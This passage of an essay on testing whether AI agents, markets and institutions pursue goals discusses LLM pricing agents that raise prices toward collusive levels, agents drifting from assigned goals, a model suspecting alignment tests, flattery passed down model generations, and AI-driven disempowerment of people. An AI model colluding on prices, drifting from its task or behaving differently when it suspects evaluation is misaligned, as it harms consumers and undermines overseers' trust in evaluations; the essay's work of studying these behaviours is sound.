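The tester can also remove programs one at a time. If a single program caused the spike, removing that program should make the spike disappear, whereas removing one of the hundred should only shrink it slightly. This check is less conclusive, because a program can trigger a spike by accident. The recovery requires only buyers who each want cheap shares, so it is not evidence of a goal to restore the old price either.

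### Language models as pricing managers

Q-learning programs need a long training period before they can set prices well, whereas a language model can start from written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 run the two shops in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. Each copy saw the last 100 periods and a file of plans and insights it had written for itself. Its instructions made the shop's long-run profit its top priority, and nothing in them suggested cooperating with its rival or punishing it.

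Prices rose above the competitive level within a 300-period run. How far they rose depended on seemingly harmless wording in the instructions. One version repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each, the first version led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for the newer model GPT-5.2.

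To see whether the copies responded to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated how each shop's price depended on both shops' previous prices. A rival's 10-cent cut predicted a cut of about 1 cent in the next period under the first version of the instructions, and about 0.2 cents under the second. A shop's own 10-cent cut predicted that its next price would still be below its usual level, by about 5 cents under the first version and 3 cents under the second. If these averages held for cuts of any size, a fall in both prices would fade with a time constant of about 1.9 periods under the first version and 0.8 under the second.

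The return to the usual price is not by itself evidence of a goal, because a shop that picked prices at random around an average would return even faster. The response to the rival is better evidence, but it is small, and it comes from ordinary price changes rather than forced ones.

Fish and colleagues then ran an experiment that would be impossible with a pea plant. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one copy's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 5% of the markup a single owner would charge. Erasing the insights could have caused some of this change. But prices fell by 0.038 when they erased the insights and inserted sentences about undercutting instead, so the content of the plans does affect the price. This supports the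 idea that the models keep prices high partly to avoid price wars, though it doesn't show whether they do so only as a means to profit.

Asking a model about its goals does not replace testing it. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shop to collude with other sellers, and the answer was no.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put the cheapest model from each of four companies into markets with four shops. When Claude ran all four shops, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from cooperation. Gemini's shops captured 72%, DeepSeek's 24% and GPT's none. The GPT shops' prices drifted above the level that a single owner would choose, and they lost customers by being too expensive. A tester who looked only at profit might wrongly conclude that they were competing hard.

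Gemini opened with the highest prices and did the most to raise prices in mixed markets, but Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more. Only GPT earned less than Gemini. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. This suggests that it does not treat a high price as a goal to defend by punishing rivals. It might defend the price level in another way, such as by refusing to follow its rivals down. A tester could find out by forcing the rivals to make larger and longer cuts.

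### Measuring whether an agent keeps to its task

Companies also use language models as *agents*, which carry out many steps of a task with little supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the tests developers use for these agents. One common score for agents that navigate toward a target gives a failed run zero. For a successful run, it divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route the agent took. The results are then averaged across runs. If the shortest route is always 10 steps, and an agent takes 10 steps in one run, 20 in another and fails in a third, it scores (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5.

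This score measures directness, much like Lee and McShea's Q, but it includes failed runs, so an agent can't look direct just because the tester left them out. It doesn't show how the agent responds to a disturbance, or whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a lack of effort toward the goal.

Testing the necessary abilities separately helps with the last question. Suppose an agent has to order parts from the cheapest of ten suppliers. It picks the lowest price 98% of the time when shown ten prices, and it can look up any supplier's price when asked. But when given the whole job, it checks three suppliers and finds the cheapest in only 30% of runs. The agent has the abilities it needs but isn't using them fully toward this goal. It may also be trying to finish quickly, which the tester can check by making each lookup faster.

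An agent that works for a long time may also gradually stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. Lassiter and Bent treat consistency of memory, context and intent over time as a separate dimension from goal-directed behavior. A single score for the whole run would not show this change, so the tester should disturb the agent early and late in the run and compare its responses.

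Suppose an agent is told to fix software bugs while keeping its computing bill under $100 a day. After ten hours it is overspending. The tester can give a fresh copy the same instructions, unfinished work and bill, but not the first agent's notes. If the fresh copy cuts spending, something in the first agent's history has probably changed what it pursues. If the fresh copy also overspends, the task may be impossible within the budget, or the model may never have given the budget much weight. Giving the old notes to another fresh copy would show whether the notes caused the change, much as the plans that Fish and colleagues implanted changed prices.

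The time horizon is a widely quoted measure of AI progress. The evaluation organization METR defines it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The horizon doesn't measure persistence, though people can easily mistake it for that. A model may finish a 27-hour task in one hour without meeting any setback, and that run wouldn't show whether the model would have returned to its course after one. A task that takes a person ten minutes can be a good test of persistence if the tester keeps moving the files the agent needs. To express an agent's recovery in time constants, the tester needs the agent's own working time, which the horizon doesn't include.

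### What rerunning, slowing down and copying can fix

Past data usually give only a rough version of the prediction that Powers's test requires. With a saved program, the tester can run the same moment many times with the disturbance and many times without it, and block the program's response in a third set of runs. The tester needs many runs because a language model may act differently each time, even from the same starting point. The spread among undisturbed runs shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

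Slowing a program down makes its actions easier to follow, but the tester has to slow its surroundings by the same factor. Otherwise, disturbances that the program could normally correct will be over before it reacts. In a simulation, the tester can slow everything together, or record the run at full speed and replay it slowly.

Testing one copy of a system doesn't show how thousands will behave when they run at once, because the copies become part of each other's surroundings. In Lee's markets, two GPT shops out of four were enough to keep prices from settling, whichever model ran the other two. A tester who observed only one GPT shop among steadier rivals could easily miss this. Testers can address the problem by rerunning the group with different numbers of copies and different partners. This takes few runs with four shops, but the number of combinations grows quickly as shops are added.

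The logs of such groups soon become too long to read. Even Fish and colleagues' 42 runs with two copies produced 88,419 sentences of plans. Only 239 contained the phrase "price war" or "pricing war", and software that compares meanings classed 221 of those as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. But searching for phrases can miss a lot. Implanting a sentence about avoiding price wars raised prices less under the instructions that already produced high prices. Fish and colleagues infer that those instructions had already inclined the models to avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't mention them. Rerunning a log from a chosen moment with one change can reveal such a tendency without anyone reading the whole log.

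Because an agent gets much of its goal from its instructions, the tester also needs to know which parts of its behavior depend on them. This is easy to test by giving copies of the agent different instructions. One copy might be told to maximize profit and another to maximize sales without losing money, while a third gets the first copy's instructions in different words. If the first two behave alike, the instructed goal probably isn't driving their behavior. If the first and third behave differently, as Fish and colleagues' models did, the tester shouldn't draw conclusions about the model from a single wording.

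With any of these methods, a model may still suspect a test and act differently because of it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behavior, but a good result could mean that the model usually behaves well or only that it behaves well when it suspects a test. Rerunning the test a thousand times won't show which is true, because every copy sees the same clues. If the copies keep notes between runs, repeating an unusual situation may even give them another clue.

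Copying the agent can help testers measure how clues that it is being tested affect its behavior. The tester gives some copies a task with an obvious sign of testing, such as a company with an implausible name, and gives others the same task without it. If the two groups behave differently, suspicion probably matters. If they behave alike, they may all have ignored the sign, or they may all have suspected a test anyway. Starting from saved moments of real work, with private details removed, leaves fewer clues than inventing a scenario. The disturbance should also be similar in kind and size to those the agent meets in ordinary work, since a supplier that raises its prices tenfold overnight could reveal the test.

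## Testing companies, markets and other slow systems that run partly on AI

Testers cannot restart a company or a market from a saved point, as they can with an AI agent. Some researchers think an institution in which AI makes many of the decisions could pursue a goal that no person or program in it chose.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, starts with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, and the group still gets there. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* because it recovers from interference and doesn't depend on who does which step. A tester would call the first property persistence and the second a kind of equifinality. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised on the idea, adds under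 the name tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such processes better than particular companies' choices do.

Critch's main example is a fictional *production web*. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, some banks automate themselves to keep up. In a fourth, most of the story happens within about a year. Critch thinks that competitive pressure drives all of them, as a control loop that keeps replacing slower ways of producing with faster ones.

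The stories end alike because Critch wrote them that way, so they offer a hypothesis about equifinality but no evidence for it. Critch also advises against calling such a process an agent. Anyone who still wants to call it one could informally require that its boundary cut across the boundaries of the people and programs that carry it out, and that it keep working when someone interferes with one of those people or programs.

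### Groups that decide what no member wants

Philosophers have a stricter idea of how a group can have goals. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts something as an agent if it represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He thinks some companies and states qualify. He argues that economists and political scientists can't make sense of what these groups do without treating them as agents, which gives us a provisional reason to think they are agents. The argument doesn't cover the pedestrians on a street, or workers on strike, whose joint action List attributes to the individual workers. He also suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of chips.

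List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a question can't always depend only on its members' judgments on that question. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy an AI program only if it is accurate, legal and affordable.

| | Accurate? | Legal? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
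| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition separately and then applies its rule, it buys a program that every director opposes. So a group can choose something none of its members wants. The example doesn't show that the board would stick to its choice. To find that out, a tester would have to see what the company does after something goes wrong with the purchase.

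A skeptic can accept all this and still say that an institution's behavior is only the sum of individual incentives. If a hundred shops automate in the same year, each did it to save money, and "competitive pressure" is just a name for a hundred separate decisions. The production web scenario also seems to have a gap. If each company's software really serves its shareholders, competition explains why the company produces so much, but not why the shareholders would stop receiving the proceeds. A defender can answer that consulting the board takes time, so each board lets its software decide more and more on its own, although all the boards would prefer that everyone slowed down.

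The skeptic and the defender may agree about the facts. Critch compares their two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. But the descriptions suggest different remedies, either changing the preferences of each company's software or reducing the competition. A behavioral test can't generally settle which description to use, but it can show whether anything at the level of the whole system compensates for a disturbance and, if so, whether the members' own aims are enough to predict that.

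### Is gradual disempowerment a goal or a drift?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to a similar end. People keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with what they want by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on their work. About 60% of US economic output, for example, goes to pay for labor. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. People might stay rich but lose their say over how the economy uses its resources. In a worse case, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy.

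Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that reinforces the trend but leaves out feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as organized opposition and open conflict.

The objection matters for testing too, because reinforcing feedback amplifies a push in either direction. A system with only this kind of feedback would not be persistent, since it would drift away from human control after a nudge that way and back toward it after the opposite nudge. But Kulveit and colleagues also make two claims about compensation. They expect rivals to displace companies that refuse to delegate to AI, and they expect companies to use their wealth to influence governments that try to protect human workers. To test the second claim, a tester could wait until a country restricts the use of AI in hiring, for example, then check whether companies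 there spend more on lobbying than companies in similar countries, and whether the restriction then loosens. A restriction that held for years with growing public support would be evidence for Jedlička's view.

### A test without an experiment

New laws, bans, bankruptcies and staff turnover can serve as the natural disturbances when Powers's test is applied to institutions. As before, the tester looks at the results only after fixing the variable, the boundary and the time window, and predicting how the event would change the variable if the system didn't resist. Bankruptcies and resignations are risky choices because a company in trouble may cause them itself, but the bankruptcy of an outside supplier can work well. Other things may change at the same time, so the tester also finds similar cases that the event didn't affect and subtracts their change from the change in the affected cases.

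*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) provides nearly everything this procedure needs, although the study wasn't designed to test for a goal. On January 13, 2024, a Seattle law began to require delivery apps to pay drivers at least $5 per delivery, or $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile if that came to more. A tester could have calculated in advance that a 20-minute, 4-mile delivery would pay at least $11.76 before tips. The average in Seattle before the law was $5.37, according to *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026), a summary by the US economic research organization NBER.

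An and colleagues used records from Gridwise, an app that helps drivers track their earnings. They compared drivers who had worked mainly in Seattle with drivers elsewhere in Washington State. Delivery apps' software offers each delivery to a driver, so programs make many of the market's routine decisions. But An and colleagues didn't study the software, so the case illustrates the method better than it shows what AI changes.

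Take drivers' monthly earnings as the candidate variable. This table applies An and colleagues' average estimates for regular drivers to someone who made 100 deliveries a month before the law:

| | Before the law | If nothing had resisted | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per month | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| Pay per delivery, with tips | $10.37 | $15.37 | $13.93 |
| Monthly earnings | $1,037 | $1,537 | $1,031 |

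The law raised the apps' payments by about $5 per delivery, counting later top-ups. The increase was smaller than the law's formula suggests because only about half of these drivers' deliveries had been in Seattle. Drivers gained almost none of the predicted $500. Tips fell by $1.51 per delivery, and drivers who kept working made 26% fewer deliveries. They waited about five minutes longer between jobs, and the share of their working time that earned money fell by 11 percentage points. Their total hours showed no clear change, though that estimate is imprecise.

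The correction took time. In the first month, tips fell but the number of deliveries didn't, and average earnings rose by about $175, but the gain didn't last. A tester who stopped after a month would have concluded that the market compensated for only part of the disturbance.

### Rival explanations for the Seattle result

A system can appear to control a quantity because some cases drop out of the data, as bankrupt companies dropped out of the database of debts. In Seattle, drivers stopped working at the same rate in both groups, and An and colleagues counted those who stopped as earning nothing. This makes it less likely that the result arose because the drivers who gained most left the sample. Gridwise covers only about a tenth of the state's drivers, probably the busier ones, so the result may not hold for occasional drivers. Drivers who had made 20 or fewer deliveries a month had no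 clear fall in deliveries, and their gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

A shared outside cause, such as people everywhere ordering fewer meals, should also have affected drivers elsewhere in the state, but their pay stayed about the same. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law. An and colleagues left out drivers who worked only in the area around Seattle, since the law could have affected them indirectly. The comparison can't rule out something that happened only in Seattle that January, but An and colleagues know of no other major change to the city's labor rules.

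Ordinary market equilibrium is much harder to separate from a goal, and An and colleagues think it is the right explanation. Anyone with a car can start delivering, so when each delivery pays more, more people join and each driver waits longer for work, until delivering is worth no more than other jobs. Within three months, newcomers made most of Seattle's deliveries, while elsewhere in the state established drivers still made twice as many as newcomers. This evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because the number of deliveries by newcomers grew about as fast in both places, and their share rose in Seattle because established drivers made fewer. An and colleagues also cite a study of Uber by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, who found that raises in pay per trip led to longer waits that left hourly earnings unchanged.

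The skeptic is right that individual incentives are enough to explain the compensation as an equilibrium. Every driver would rather earn more, yet together they keep earnings from rising, so a fairly ordinary market can hold steady something that none of its drivers wants held steady. This explanation doesn't refute the market's goal in the behavioral sense, just as a known mechanism in *E. coli* doesn't refute the bacterium's, but it does correct the description of that goal. If pay in other jobs rose by 10%, a market aiming for $1,037 a month would keep drivers' earnings there, whereas equilibrium predicts that their earnings would rise too. If they did, the market would be controlling the gap in pay between delivery work and other work.

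The theory also predicts that a pay rule would raise earnings permanently if the number of drivers were fixed and customers didn't cut their orders too sharply, which a city could test. Testing a pay cut would be useful too, since Seattle and Uber both pushed pay up. After a cut, drivers should leave until the remaining ones earn about what they did before.

Two companies in the market, Uber Eats and Instacart, may have had an aim of their own when they stopped letting Seattle customers tip while ordering. Tips fell most on their apps. An and colleagues can't tell whether the change was the most profitable response to the law or a way to turn drivers against it. If the aim was political, the companies should bring back tipping during ordering once they accept that the law is permanent.

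### Daisyworld as a null model

The equilibrium in Seattle still depends on drivers knowing what they earn. In *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, Watson and Lovelock (1983) showed that a system can regulate itself even when its parts sense and compare nothing. They invented a planet, Daisyworld, where black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while white daisies reflect sunlight and cool it. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) explain that Daisyworld was meant to show that global regulation can emerge automatically.

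Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing at 5°C and 40°C. At a temperature T, their growth rate is

growth = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

multiplied by the share of the ground that is still bare. Daisies die at a rate of 0.3. Their numbers stop changing when growth equals death, and since both kinds die at the same rate, both must then be growing at the same rate. This is possible only if black daisies are as far above 22.5°C as white ones are below it. Black ground reflects 25% of the light and white ground 75%. In the model, each extra percentage point of reflection makes a patch 0.2 degrees cooler than its neighbors, so the gap is 10 degrees. Black daisies therefore settle at 27.5°C and white ones at 17.5°C, although nothing in the model stores either number.

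At those temperatures the growth formula gives 0.918, so 0.3/0.918, or 33%, of the ground is bare. Bare ground stays at 22.5°C. When the sun is weak, black daisies cover nearly all of the other 67%, and Daisyworld averages about 26°C. As the sun gets 84% brighter, white daisies replace the black ones and the average falls to about 19°C. Over the same range, a planet without daisies would warm from about 5°C to 51°C.

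A tester who knew only these temperatures would report a controlled variable and unusually strong compensation. It would be a mistake to conclude that the planet has an aim, but removing parts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because black daisies alone still steady the temperature considerably. In another version, white clouds form over the black daisies, so both kinds cool the planet. The white daisies die out, and the black ones regulate the temperature by themselves. Daisyworld therefore meets Critch's informal requirement that a system keep working when someone interferes with a part, which suggests that meeting it is weak evidence that the whole system has a goal.

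The model is a good null model for an economy because competition also makes some members grow and others shrink. Suppose companies that rely on AI do well when wages are high, and their growth lowers wages by reducing demand for workers. Companies that rely on people do well when wages are low, and their growth raises wages. Wages could then return to the same level after many disturbances without any company trying to hold them there. Before attributing a wage goal to this economy, a tester should simulate it with realistic rates of growth and failure and check whether wages recover as quickly in the simulation as in the real economy.

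In the Daisyworld model, individual daisies never change color, so the temperature recovers only as fast as daisies grow and die. If wages recover in a month while companies take years to grow or fail, the companies must have changed what they do. A slow recovery is harder to interpret because the growth and failure of companies could also explain it. Lenton and Lovelock report that mutation and natural selection can widen the range over which Daisyworld regulates its temperature, so even regulation that improves with time doesn't require an aim.

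### Where the system ends, and whether it is still the same one

A loop between software and people has no obvious boundary. A video app's program learns from what people watch, and what they watch depends partly on what the program recommends. Suppose the share of viewing that goes to angry political videos started at very different levels in several countries but is now about 20% in all of them. The program may be holding the share there because that keeps people watching longest, or viewers may seek out that much anger anyway. Or perhaps neither would produce that share without the other.

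Natural disturbances can separate these possibilities. If a country requires the app to show the newest videos first, the program no longer chooses what viewers see. If the share still stayed at 20%, that would suggest the viewers were keeping it there. If the share changed, the tester could look at how the same program behaves with a new audience, such as users who switch to the app after a rival shuts down. If these new viewers seek out little anger elsewhere but also end up at 20%, the program is the better candidate for having the goal. If different audiences end up at different levels, the tester should treat the program and its viewers as one system and claim a goal only for that system.

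The audience also changes. If 5% of viewers leave each month and newcomers replace them, 54% of the original viewers remain after a year and 29% after two. The audience barely changes during a disturbance that the loop corrects in two weeks. But over two years, the tester can't tell whether viewers' tastes returned or viewers with different tastes arrived. Following only the viewers who stayed would bring back the problem of survival, because the app may suit them best.

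A tester can reasonably treat a system as the same one throughout a test if whatever does the correcting lasts longer than the correction. This resembles López-Díaz and Gershenson's advice to identify the structures that persist over the chosen window. For a company with a ten-year debt goal, those structures might be its loan contracts or a written policy, and the tester should check that these did last. They can't be its managers or its planning software, which will probably be gone by then. A merger halfway through usually ends the record.

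Successive AI models are an extreme case, because the developer replaces the entire program each time. Developers sometimes train a new model partly on text that the previous one wrote, so a habit can pass down the line. Suppose a share f of the training text comes from the previous model and the rest from people, and each model simply copies the average habits in its training text. Then

new model's deviation from people's habits = f × previous model's deviation

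If f is 0.4 and one model is unusually flattering, its successor keeps 40% of the excess flattery, the next model 16% and the one after that 6%. Nothing is steering the models back to a human level of flattery, though it may look as if something is. They return to it for the same reason that the water in von Bertalanffy's tub returns to 200 liters.

A lasting push can expose the difference, as it did for the tub. If the developer permanently removes half the flattery from the human text, a line of models that only copies will settle at the new, lower level. If the flattery instead returns to its old level, earlier models may have put it back by choosing or writing the training text for later ones, or the staff may have put it back because customers complained about a colder model. To find out which, the tester has to treat the selection of training text as part of the system and see who or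 what changed it.

The unit of time in such a test is one model generation. Five models released over two years give at most four steps from one generation to the next, which is a short record even if the training method never changed. If the developer changed the tests, text sources and grading each time, the five models are more like five separate systems than one system changing over time.

### Goals of the whole and goals of the parts

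A hypothetical insurer refuses about 12% of claims every year, although nobody there remembers choosing that figure. An AI program decides most claims and staff review the rest. The company as a whole may be holding the rate at 12%. Each part may instead be following its own rule, and the combined rate happens to be 12%. Or feedback may keep the rate steady, like the temperature on Daisyworld, because people with doubtful claims leave the insurer when refusals rise and join when refusals fall.

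Suppose the program's supplier goes bankrupt and the replacement program is more lenient, so refusals drop to 8%. Some years later, most of the claims staff leave for a rival, and refusals drop again because their replacements are also lenient.

| Explanation | After the lenient program arrives | After the lenient staff arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds the rate | Staff refuse more claims until the rate is 12% | The new staff or the program become stricter until the rate is 12% |
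| Each part follows its own rule | The rate stays near 8% | The rate stays lower |
| Customers come and go | The rate recovers slowly as people with doubtful claims join | The rate recovers slowly in the same way |

The tester can separate the first explanation from the third by comparing similar claims from before and after the recovery. If the company is holding the rate, it will refuse claims that it would have paid a few months earlier. If customers are coming and going, it will treat similar claims alike but receive a larger number of doubtful ones.

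The company's recovery would be especially strong evidence of goal-directedness if some part of the company had to act against its own interest. Suppose staff earn a bonus for every claim they approve, yet still refuse more claims after the lenient program arrives. Something in the company must be outweighing the bonus. A company can order its staff to act this way, whereas a market has no way to make a Seattle driver give up income to keep average earnings steady.

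Even this wouldn't show that nobody chose the 12%. A finance director might be watching the monthly figures and asking for stricter reviews whenever they fall. The goal would then belong to a member, and the tester would expect the rate to drift once that director retires. If it doesn't drift, the tester still has to check whether a deputy who shared the aim took over. A stronger case would need records showing that every person and program that could have held the target left at some point without passing it on, and that the rate still recovered from new disturbances. At the insurer, the cause might be something like a forgotten line in the budget formula that cuts the money for claims whenever payments run high.
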